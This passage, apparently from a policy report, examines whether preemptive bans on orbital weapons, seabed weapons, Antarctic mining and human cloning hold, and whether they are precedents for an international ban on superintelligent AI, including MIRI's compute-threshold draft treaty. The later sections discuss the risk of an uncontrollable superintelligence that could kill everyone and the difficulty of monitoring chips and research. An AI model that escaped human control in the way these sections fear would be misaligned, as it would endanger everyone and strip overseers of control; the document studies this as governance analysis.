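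Other sources of organs may remove the temptation to obtain them by cloning. Surgeons have transplanted hearts and kidneys from genetically modified pigs into living patients since 2022, with mixed results. Reprogrammed stem cells can be made without a cloned embryo, but nobody can yet grow a whole transplantable organ from them. The American entrepreneur Bryan Johnson announced in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn", but he had only had some of his cells reprogrammed (Landymore, 2026, *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*).

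### The ban on heritable genome editing

The same European convention also preemptively bans heritable gene editing, which has developed faster than cloning. Article 13 allows doctors to change a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if they do not aim to alter the genes of that person's descendants. The convention opened for signature in April 1997, before CRISPR arrived in 2012 and made it cheap and fairly easy to cut DNA at a chosen place.

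Even in 1997, governments were less sure about heritable genetic changes than about cloning. UNESCO's declaration said only that such changes "could be" contrary to human dignity and asked its bioethics committee to study them, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *UNESCO Declarations on Bioethics and Human Rights*. Changing an embryo's genes might prevent a serious disease, but few people could name a comparable benefit from cloning.

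In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Their father had HIV, and He Jiankui had tried to disable the gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Neither girl got the natural mutation he meant to copy. The editing also brought them little benefit, because doctors can already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm. A third edited child was born the following year.

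China had not joined the European convention, so Article 13 did not apply to He. His work broke Chinese guidelines, but these carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine without a licence. Since 2021 it has been a crime in China to implant an edited or cloned human embryo.

He Jiankui was able to produce children because editing can begin with ordinary fertility treatment. A fertilised embryo with a few altered genes has a reasonable chance of becoming a baby, while almost all cloned embryos die. Once the editing tool existed, a single laboratory could therefore defy the general opposition to heritable editing, even though the result had almost no medical value. He seems to have wanted scientific fame, a reward that an estimate of medical benefits would not include.

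After the case, some scientists wanted a stricter rule and others wanted a way to get permission. In March 2019 a group of 18 from seven countries called for a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide to go ahead. An international commission of scientific academies said in 2020 that nobody should try again until editing was reliable, and that the first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene. The Council of Europe's bioethics committee reviewed Article 13 and decided in 2021 not to change it.

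Companies have now entered the field. In 2025 the American firms Preventive and Manhattan Genomics announced research on correcting disease genes in embryos, and Preventive said it had raised about $30 million. That May, three scientific and industry bodies for gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Since late 2015 Congress has used budget laws to stop the US drug regulator from considering any trial that would create a genetically modified child. To run one, a company would need American law to change or would have to go to a more permissive country.

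For now, editing embryos has little medical benefit. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease can test several embryos and use a healthy one. Editing would be the only way to have a healthy, genetically related child in rare cases, such as when both parents have cystic fibrosis and every embryo would inherit it. The market would be far larger if companies could safely reduce the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease, but these involve many genes, most of which have several functions.

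Britain allows one kind of heritable change. Since 2015 its clinics have been able to apply for a licence to move the nuclear genes of a fertilised egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, so that a mother does not pass on a mitochondrial disease. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported eight births. The method is a form of nuclear transfer, and girls born through it will pass the donor's mitochondria to their own children. If Britain had ratified the convention, it would have had to either argue that Article 13 did not cover this treatment or withdraw from the convention.

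## Whether the treaties changed what states did

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit or on the seabed. Nobody has mined Antarctica, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The bans may have caused this, or it may have happened without them. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes compliance, where conduct matches a rule, from effectiveness, where the rule changed the conduct. Mongolia complies with the Seabed Treaty, but it has no coast and no nuclear weapons, so it would not have put missiles on the ocean floor even without the treaty.

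### The case that the bans were empty

The sceptical argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The banned activity had no payoff, because a permitted substitute did the job better or because hardly anyone had a use for it.
2. States do not pursue activities that have no payoff.
3. They would therefore have left the activity alone without a treaty, so the treaty made no difference.

Critics doubted the Outer Space Treaty's practical value even before it was in force. *The Province of All Mankind* reports that the Chicago Tribune joked that no "wars of liberation" were brewing on Jupiter, and that the New York Times called the treaty's benefits "more psychological than practical". The historian Walter McDougall, writing during the dispute over President Reagan's plan for missile defences in space, called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. He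 mocked diplomats for celebrating as if astronauts and cosmonauts with flags and ray guns would otherwise have fought a colonial war on the Moon.

The political scientist Everett Dolman is harsher, calling the treaty "a slick diplomatic maneuver that bought more time for the United States" and describing the negotiations as a contest over "who could out-cooperate whom". He is accusing the superpowers of acting selfishly, but that doesn't mean the treaty had no effect. If it bought time and checked Soviet expansion, as he claims, it changed what at least one government did.

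In a passage quoted in The Space Review, Dolman also proposed that the United States withdraw from the treaty and seize military control of low Earth orbit. His wish to leave suggests that the treaty constrains at least some states, although he seems to object mainly to its ban on national ownership.

Both superpowers could build orbital weapons, though some sceptics say they could not yet do so. The sceptics' argument that the ban did not change what states did therefore works only if the weapons were not worth building.

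### Why perfect compliance proves little

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made the general version of this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that states usually obey their treaties even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that punishment was unnecessary. Downs and colleagues replied that states obey because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

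They compared this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. She finds that orchestras in her district play as accurately as those in a neighbouring one, despite having 75% fewer rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals waste money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to write, and so choose the obligations against which their compliance is measured.

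This selection effect can mislead. Suppose ten states could build a weapon. Eight do not want it and sign a ban, while two want it and refuse to sign. Ten years later, only those two have the weapon. Every member has complied, and members have behaved differently from non-members, but every state has done what it would have done without the treaty. Now suppose one of the eight came to want the weapon in the sixth year and the treaty stopped it from building one. The record would look the same, although the treaty would have prevented one of three weapons programmes.

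Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states depart a long way from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties need stronger threats because states have more to gain from cheating on them. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement, and either can punish cheating by abandoning the agreement. Threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut, but even threatening to abandon it for ever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

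The history of arms control gives this argument some support. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons despite a limit of 33,000, and Japan built a cruiser 20% larger than it had announced. SALT II required much less. By Downs and colleagues' count, it would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50% to 70%.

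Preemptive bans are a difficult case for this method. To estimate what states would have done without a treaty, Downs and colleagues suggest using either the situation at signing or the trend in the years before. In 1967 there were no nuclear weapons in orbit and the number was not rising, so either estimate gives a depth of zero, even if the treaty prevented a race that was about to start. The method suits treaties that reduce something that already exists, such as tariffs or pollution.

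Political scientists have since tried to correct for selection by comparing a treaty's members with outsiders that seemed equally likely to join, but their results conflict. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference came from the kind of country that accepted the rule. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied using another method and still found an effect. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found in 2016 that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, after allowing for selection.

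Such methods are of little use for the four bans, because there are no proven violations to count. A rough comparison with the few states outside the treaties favours the sceptics. China had nuclear weapons and satellites for more than a decade before it joined the Outer Space Treaty in 1983, but it put no bombs in orbit. France, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea never joined the Seabed Treaty, and none of them is known to have put a missile on the seabed. But these countries had far less money for unusual weapons than the United States and the Soviet Union did, so we can't infer much about the superpowers from them.

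### Officials who saw a payoff

Officials in the same government could disagree about whether a weapon was worth having, so it is too simple to say that the weapon offered no benefit. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff expected orbital weapons to compete with missiles before long, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency saw only an expensive arms race.

Military interest went beyond bombs in orbit. In 1959 the US Army drew up plans for a base on the Moon with a nuclear reactor and a crew of up to 12, according to *The Province of All Mankind*. The Army wanted the project to have the same priority as the wartime atomic bomb project. General Bernard Schriever, a leader of the Air Force's missile programme, showed Congress maps of what he said was a Soviet plan for the "strategic aerospace envelopment" of the world.

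These officers lost the argument, mostly for reasons other than the treaty. The government cancelled Dyna-Soar, a military spaceplane, in 1963 after spending $400 million, because it had no clear purpose. A project to intercept satellites ended after the Soviet Union stopped objecting to spy satellites. Officials cancelled the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a crewed reconnaissance station, as redundant two years after the treaty was signed.

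The sceptics are therefore right about the civilian leaders who made the decisions. But other leaders might have listened to Schriever, and a treaty can restrain later officials who disagree with the ones who signed it. The idea of attacking the ground from space still has supporters. *Orbital Bombardment* (Szutar, 2026), a research paper for the US Air War College by a Space Force officer, is also titled "Global Strike from Space for the Win". The paper is not official policy.

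Some outside observers also expected the weapons to appear. In January 1968 The Harvard Crimson's *Nuclear Weapons and Outer Space* described the treaty as "already crumbling". The editorial argued that political restraint rarely survives once engineers have solved the technical problems. It added that advances in missile defence might push both countries to keep warheads permanently in orbit.

Neither country did so, which counts against the idea that states build whatever they can. But missile defences did not advance as the editorial feared either. A 1991 Russian military report attributed the slowdown of the Soviet fractional orbital missile to the lack of an effective American missile defence, not to international law. Law may still have contributed indirectly, because the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty was one reason the United States had so little missile defence.

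### Weapons that states build out of fear

States sometimes pursue a weapon they don't want, because they fear a rival will get it first. General Donald Putt told Congress in 1958 that the United States needed the capability to control space, but stressed that he was not saying it should exercise that control.

In a hypothetical example, a weapon costs 5 to build and gives its owner no advantage over a rival that has none, but a state that faces the weapon without having one loses 20. Both states would prefer that neither built it. If each thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will build it, each expects to lose 8 by going without, so both spend the 5. A treaty that convinced each state that the chance was only 10% would reduce the expected loss to 2, and neither would build.

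This treaty would need no punishments, because each state would obey as long as it expected the other to. It would also be deep, as Downs and colleagues define the term, since both states would have built the weapon without it. Their argument that deeper treaties need stronger punishments applies when a state would gain by cheating even if its rival obeyed. They accept that coordination problems, where each side mainly needs to know what the other will do, are different.

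The orbital competition may have been partly a problem of this kind. The Soviet tests of 1967 frightened Americans in a way that could have started a race. A congressman called for Defense Secretary McNamara to resign for reacting so calmly, and some Americans demanded an orbital weapon of their own, but the government did not build one. Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security Council staff warned against accusing Moscow of a breach that Washington could not prove, because doing so would "degrade the Treaty in the eyes of the world".

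Keeny's advice is evidence that the treaty influenced officials, but only in how they talked about a rival's weapon. McNamara already thought the weapon too poor to copy, so the treaty did not make the United States give one up. A single document is also weak evidence of why a government made a decision. An article in The Space Review makes this criticism of a theory that the superpowers agreed to the treaty to save money on space. The theory relies mainly on one document, when hundreds of others probably exist and some may contradict it.

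### Lobbies, routines and protests

*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) describes a school of thought that blames wars on groups with an interest in weapons, and holds that arms control should break up the organisations and cultures that produce weapons. A preemptive ban could stop such groups from forming, which might be easier than breaking them up later. Once a weapon is in production, officers build careers on it, companies depend on the orders, and legislators defend the jobs.

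No oil company had invested in an Antarctic field by 1991, so no established industry was fighting to protect one. With cloning, scientists who wanted to use cloned embryos had already organised, and governments sympathetic to them blocked the wider of the two proposed treaties. However, the lack of a lobby may only mean there was nothing worth lobbying for. A clearer test of the theory would be a powerful group that was growing when a ban arrived and then declined because of it. Schriever's allies don't provide that test, because they were losing their projects before the Outer Space Treaty existed.

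Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues were criticising, gave another reason to expect treaties to affect what states do. Abram Chayes had been the State Department's legal adviser when the UN passed its resolution against orbital bombs. The two argued in 1993 that governments lack the time to keep reassessing the advantages and disadvantages of every rule, so officials who have accepted an obligation normally follow it as a matter of routine. They also thought that negotiating a treaty could change officials' views of their country's interests.

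Chayes and Chayes attributed most violations to vague wording, changed circumstances or a government's inability to keep its promises. They wanted states to deal with violations through consultation, practical help and greater openness. In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Downs writes that this school considers formal enforcement provisions "almost irrelevant".

Routine probably helps keep an unimportant ban in place, because nobody in government has a reason to reopen the question. It protects a ban much less once the banned activity becomes valuable, because officials then have a strong reason to reconsider it.

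A ban gives other governments and the public a standard to appeal to. General Earle Wheeler told senators in 1967 that world opinion would exert "a restraining influence" on a state considering a violation of the Outer Space Treaty. Opponents of anti-satellite weapons and of Reagan's missile-defence plan later based part of their case on the treaty.

Governments accused of breaking a ban tend to deny the accusation rather than reject the ban, as Russia has done over its reported nuclear satellite and its Antarctic surveys. Such denials are easy to make, and protests have not stopped the surveys. But a government that has called an accusation propaganda would find it awkward to threaten others openly with the weapon.

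### Early rules as material for later ones

Some scholars of the laws of war think an early ban can be valuable even if it fails. They would judge it both by whether it controlled the weapon and by how later negotiators used it.

An earlier ban of this kind, on poison gas shells, collapsed once gas became useful. At the Hague in 1899, states agreed not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed such shells. The American delegate Alfred Thayer Mahan objected that nobody could yet show they were inhumane. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, and Germany's defenders used the ban's narrow wording as an excuse, pointing out that a cylinder is not a projectile. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

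States again outlawed the use of gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned production and possession, and set up an international inspectorate. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes the ban as a law that grew into a taboo, and stresses the importance of the inspectors.

The early ban on bombing from balloons had a weaker influence. When French aircraft bombed German factories in 1915, France said the factories made poison gas, which suggests it felt a need to justify the attack. In 1923 a commission of jurists wrote rules against bombing to terrorise civilians. No government adopted them, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings of Japan. States did not agree on a detailed treaty about attacks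 from the air until 1977, after air forces had destroyed dozens of cities.

The earlier rules may not have caused the later ones. The agreements of 1925 and 1977 came after wars in which gas and bombing had killed huge numbers of people, and governments might have written them even if there had been no earlier rules.

The influence of earlier texts is clearer where negotiators copied their wording. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty took language from the Antarctic Treaty and earlier UN resolutions, sometimes word for word. By 1984 four more agreements had built on the Outer Space Treaty, covering the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage, the registration of spacecraft and activities on the Moon. An existing text saves negotiators time and leaves them fewer points to argue about, but it does not make a government more willing to give up something valuable. The space powers, for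 example, stayed out of the Moon Agreement.

### What evidence the four bans supply

Three kinds of evidence could show that a preemptive ban changed what states did. A government might cancel a programme because of the ban, its officials might privately cite the ban as a reason for restraint, or it might keep complying after the banned activity became worthwhile. The 1963 test ban provides evidence of the first kind, because it ended hopes for the Orion spacecraft after engineers had worked on it for years.

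| Ban | Cancelled programmes | Internal papers | Conduct after the payoff rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | None known | Keeny's advice to protect the treaty's standing; no known paper in which officials gave up a weapon because of it | Not yet clear; Russia's reported nuclear satellite would be the first direct test |
| Weapons of mass destruction on the seabed | None known | American officials recommended the treaty partly because it affected no programme | Not yet clear; reports of Russia's Skif missile do not show a nuclear-armed one beyond the twelve-mile zone |
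| Antarctic mining | No mines, but states abandoned a finished system for licensing them | Australian officials advised against seeking a ban | No drilling, but probably no profit in it yet; Russian surveys continue |
| Human reproductive cloning | None known | Little, because most of the rules are national laws | No proven birth, but cloning remains dangerous and few people want it |

The best evidence that a ban changed policy comes from Antarctica, where governments had planned to allow mining under the 1988 minerals convention. The United States also insisted on an exit clause in the ban, which it would have had little reason to do if it had expected the ban to have no effect.

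It is much less clear that the ban has prevented any mining. Oil passed $140 a barrel in 2008, and no party asked to lift the ban. But even adjusted for inflation, that was less than the price at which one geologist thought Antarctic oil would become profitable.

The nearest comparison for cloning is He Jiankui's gene editing, which a criminal law might have deterred. But editing was also far easier than cloning, so his case is only weak evidence that the cloning bans made a difference.

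If Russia puts a nuclear weapon in orbit, the ban will have failed once the weapon became more useful. If it does not, the reason will be harder to identify. Russian leaders might be respecting the treaty, they might fear the reaction of China and other countries whose satellites would be at risk, or they might have decided that a ground-based missile could do the same job. Historians would need Russian government papers to tell these motives apart.

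## Whether these bans are precedents for forbidding superintelligent AI

People who want to forbid superintelligence often hear that nobody can stop a powerful technology. Many of them reply that governments have done so before. Set out step by step, their argument is:

1. States have forbidden technologies before anyone used them.
2. Those bans have mostly held.
3. Superintelligence does not exist yet.
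4. States could therefore forbid it in time.

States have banned technologies early, but rarely. Pursuit's *Disarmament* points out that states outlawed most banned weapons only years after first using them, and names blinding lasers as a prominent exception. The early bans have mostly held, but this is weak evidence that a ban on superintelligent AI would hold, because states tend to sign bans on things they do not want. Treating the early bans as precedents also assumes that superintelligence resembles the earlier technologies in whatever made those bans last.

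### Who uses the argument

In late 2025 about 68,000 people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, according to *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on AI and legal personality. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. By September 2026 there were bills to ban superintelligence in the United States and Britain (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). An American bill would make the ban permanent and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A national law would not bind other countries, and *From Slaves to Synths?* warns that prohibition can drive a technology underground or offshore.

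Campaigners for an international ban on superintelligence mostly cite treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which states already had when they negotiated the treaties. Miotti (2026), who runs the pro-ban group ControlAI, notes in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This comparison only weakly supports a preemptive ban, because nine states now have nuclear weapons and fear of retaliation probably explains much of their restraint. If a single superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, a treaty that worked only as well as nuclear non-proliferation would fail.

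The weapons treaties are more useful as models for verification. The page *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites them for this purpose. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), applied principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to a proposed limit on the computing power used to develop AI.

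In *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), Wasil, Barnett and colleagues studied five security arrangements and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

The treaties with the strongest inspections, such as those on chemical weapons and on American and Soviet missiles, covered weapons that states already owned. Among the four preemptive bans, only the Antarctic one gives inspectors broad access, and mining there has not yet been worth doing. A ban on superintelligence would have to take effect before the technology exists and be hard to evade, and none of these treaties met both conditions for something that states badly wanted.

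### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most detailed proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty with notes on the precedents for each article. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could veto its decisions. The ban would last until superintelligence could be made safe, which might take decades.

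Article I of the draft forbids parties to develop superintelligence or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. The draft is meant to stop a threat from arising, and its notes contrast this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits a threat that already exists. The notes cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent for a preventive ban, but do not mention orbital weapons, the seabed, Antarctica or cloning.

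The laser protocol shows that states can agree to give up a weapon just before it enters service. But the weapon added little to what armies could already do with rifles. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol is not meant to stop anyone from testing such a laser or making one by accident. They want stricter wording for superintelligence because nobody knows how close a developer could safely come to building it.

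Other articles rely on precedents for particular mechanisms. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which shows that states can agree on a numerical limit. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits below what navies already had, so its parties had to scrap ships, though they repeatedly broke the treaty.

According to the draft's notes, precedents show that states can carry out such a plan, not that it will work. In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) similarly said that he cites past treaties to show that the proposal is not unheard of, not that it would be easy. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She found that such comparisons can be useful even when the technologies differ, partly because they lead people to take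 ambitious proposals seriously and show what has failed.

These bans show that states sometimes restrict a technology in advance, but not whether they would restrict one that they expected to make them rich or powerful.

### Means, motive and opportunity

One participant in an online forum discussion listed activities that states had banned before anyone did them, including this report's four main cases. The list also included military bases on the Moon, fractional orbital missiles and, as a doubtful case, blinding lasers. A critic suspected that means, motive or opportunity was missing in every case. Others argued that submarines were better than satellites for carrying nuclear missiles, and that an army has little reason to blind soldiers it can shoot.

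The participant who made the list answered that some cases passed the test. Companies had developed blinding lasers and were offering them for sale, and governments had been about to regulate Antarctic mining when they decided to ban it. The participant also denied claiming that a ban on human-level AI would be easy, and said it would be interesting if a serious study found that nothing like such a ban had ever happened.

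States sometimes had the means to do what they banned, contrary to what the critics suggested. Both superpowers could have put a bomb in orbit in 1967, and the US Army had ordered its lasers. But the critics were largely right that states had little motive, because in each case they could get most of what the activity offered in another way or did not expect to want it soon.

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, gives a reason to be careful with that conclusion in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). He argues that people underestimate how often states have held back from a technology, because they remember the weapons that were built and forget the others. He adds that people often assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. The United States, Britain and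 the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust, and the United States stopped trying to control the weather in war.

American advisers recorded their low opinion of orbital bombs years before the ban, so it was not a product of hindsight. Hindsight could distort judgments more for programmes with fewer surviving records. Maas also finds that the reasons for restraint included cost, bureaucratic rivalry, treaty commitments and moral concern, so low value is not the only thing that can stop a technology.

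Maas is still doubtful about AI. Technologies that a state gave up on its own often needed long development, had uncertain benefits and offered no profitable uses along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He judged in 2022 that these conditions were weaker or absent for AI, and its profitable uses have multiplied since.

### The path to superintelligence already pays

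Nobody has yet gained anything from superintelligence itself, so a ban on it would still be preemptive. The difficulty is that companies can make money immediately from each improvement in general-purpose AI along the way. By contrast, a half-developed orbital bomb had no customers, and an Antarctic oil survey produces no oil.

Anthropic, a leading AI company, reported revenue equivalent to about $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). It had 11,900 customers paying more than $100,000 a year (TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*, 2026). Many businesses therefore already find AI systems worth buying.

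Anthropic has large revenue, but whether it made a profit in the third quarter of 2026 depends on the measure. *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports* (Dina, 2026) says the company was profitable on an adjusted basis, which usually leaves out some costs. But 24/7 Wall St. (2026), in *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026*, links to a report of a $567 million operating loss that quarter. By a strict measure, the work may not yet be profitable for Anthropic, though its customers presumably gain more than they spend. Governments would also count economic growth and military uses as benefits.

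Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes. Its suppliers and lenders, as well as its shareholders, would therefore have reasons to resist a ban. No comparable industry was defending Antarctic mining in 1991.

Scher compares AI with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer until the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted them. He puts the CFC market at around $10 billion when states agreed to the protocol, and Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion in August 2025. This exaggerates the gap, because it compares a market's sales with a company's stock value. But Anthropic's annualised revenue alone is about eight times his figure for CFCs, before adjusting for inflation.

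### Can useful AI be separated from superintelligence?

The ban on orbital weapons did not burden satellite operators, because a weather satellite does not need to carry weapons. A ban on superintelligence would also place little burden on AI companies if they could keep improving useful AI without coming closer to superintelligence.

Some supporters of the 2025 statement think they could. In comments published by the Future of Life Institute, Johnnie Moore, an American evangelical leader, called for the rapid development of AI tools that cure diseases but not of "autonomous smarter-than-human machines". That distinction is fairly clear for a program that only reads medical scans but much less clear for a general-purpose system, because the skills that let it carry out a long research project for a customer could also help it design its successor. Scher accepts that more powerful AI is both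 more useful and more dangerous.

The MIRI draft tries to separate the two mainly by the scale of training. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, and the total number of arithmetic operations this takes is a rough measure of the computing used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

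| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Running existing models | Allowed, with monitoring of all but small groups of chips |
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve, using listed methods only |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
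| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Forbidden above 10²³ operations |
| Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery | Allowed |
| Research on better general training methods or AI chips | Monitored or forbidden |

The draft would set a low limit on the computation used to train a model. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the draft would allow, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could go on using those models, so AI companies would keep much of what they sell today, but they would lose the better models they expect to sell later. They could run permitted models on some of the computing power they have ordered, but they would probably need much less of it.

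Governments would enforce the limits by moving any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would take two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily train a forbidden model.

That protection would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, each year, better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to a third. After four years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations to train would take about 1.2 × 10²², which 16 H100 chips could perform in nine days. The draft therefore restricts research as well as training.

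Research is much harder to inspect than chips. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers might find a new method that needs far less computing power. Scher calls verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points.

One of the draft's precedents is a restriction that officials found hard to keep once the technology had large commercial uses. The United States used arms export rules to restrict the private development of cryptography until 1996. By then, banks and internet companies needed strong encryption, and the government removed most of the remaining controls in 2000.

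Negotiations on a cloning ban failed because countries disagreed about research, even though a law can ban cloned births by forbidding one act, placing a cloned embryo in a womb. Nobody knows of a comparable final step in building superintelligence, so the draft ban has to forbid a lot of work that might be harmless.

The draft also assumes that existing models are safe to leave running. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models probably could not speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. AI has improved considerably since then. Miotti recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. If existing models could do dangerous work, inspectors would have to check what people used them for as well as whether anyone was training new ones. The draft warns that this would be harder and might become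 impossible.

### A technology that could destroy its owner

Supporters of a ban reply that superintelligence would not benefit its makers, because nobody could control it. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that no state has an interest in a technology that could strip every state of its sovereignty. Scher similarly argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its rivals, whereas a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone, including its makers.

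The strength of this reply depends on how likely a government thinks the disaster is. Suppose a state would gain 100 from a superintelligence it could control and lose 1,000 from one it couldn't. It should then build one only if the chance of losing control is below about 9%. At 5% it expects to gain 45, while at 20% it expects to lose 120.

Experts' risk estimates fall on both sides of that hypothetical threshold. In a 2023 survey cited in the draft, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more. A larger estimate of the damage would lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable. But a government that believes its own engineers can keep control will mainly see the benefits. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* supports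 an international agreement but accepts that the major military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage.

A government that fears disaster may still race if it expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway. Scher and colleagues attribute this reasoning to Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race because it would go on without him. A treaty could reassure governments if they all feared disaster, but a government that thought the danger was exaggerated would have much to gain by cheating.

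We can learn little from the four preemptive bans about whether fear of disaster would be enough to make states forbid superintelligent AI. States gave up orbital bombs and Antarctic minerals because they expected to gain little from them soon, not because they feared that pursuing a large gain would destroy them.

### When nobody knows who would win

Governments may also find it easier to agree to a ban while they are unsure who would win the race. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Neither country could be certain that such a small lead would decide the outcome, so both might prefer a ban to a race.

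But a ban can look unfair to both the leading country and the one behind it. The draft concedes that the United States would lose its technological lead. China might worry that it would be stuck with fewer chips and weaker models. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, as cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They argue that the superpowers agreed on non-proliferation only after each had become vulnerable to the other, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers reach a similar understanding.

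Giving the United States and China equal vetoes might ease the problem, but the two rivals would then have to agree on every inspection of a suspected site, including sites in their own territory.

### The cost of waiting

The case for acting soon is partly economic. As businesses come to depend more on each new model, a government gives up more by stopping the next one. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October 2026, according to TMTPost.

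Waiting also makes a ban harder to verify. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces, so inspectors could currently monitor chip production by watching a few factories. Miotti expects that within a few years, better methods and more efficient chips could make the resources needed for superintelligence too small to monitor. A government that expected inspections could also hide chips before the inspectors arrived.

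However, few governments will accept the sacrifices needed to stop AI before it does something alarming, and by the time its power is obvious, its benefits may be obvious too. An accident could change opinion quickly, as two oil spills in 1989 helped to do on Antarctic mining, but nobody can count on an accident that is frightening enough to produce a treaty and small enough to recover from.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. The orbital ban developed similarly, from a non-binding resolution in 1963 to a treaty in 1967. The superpowers could wait four years because neither was deploying bombs in orbit, whereas AI companies would keep training larger models between steps.
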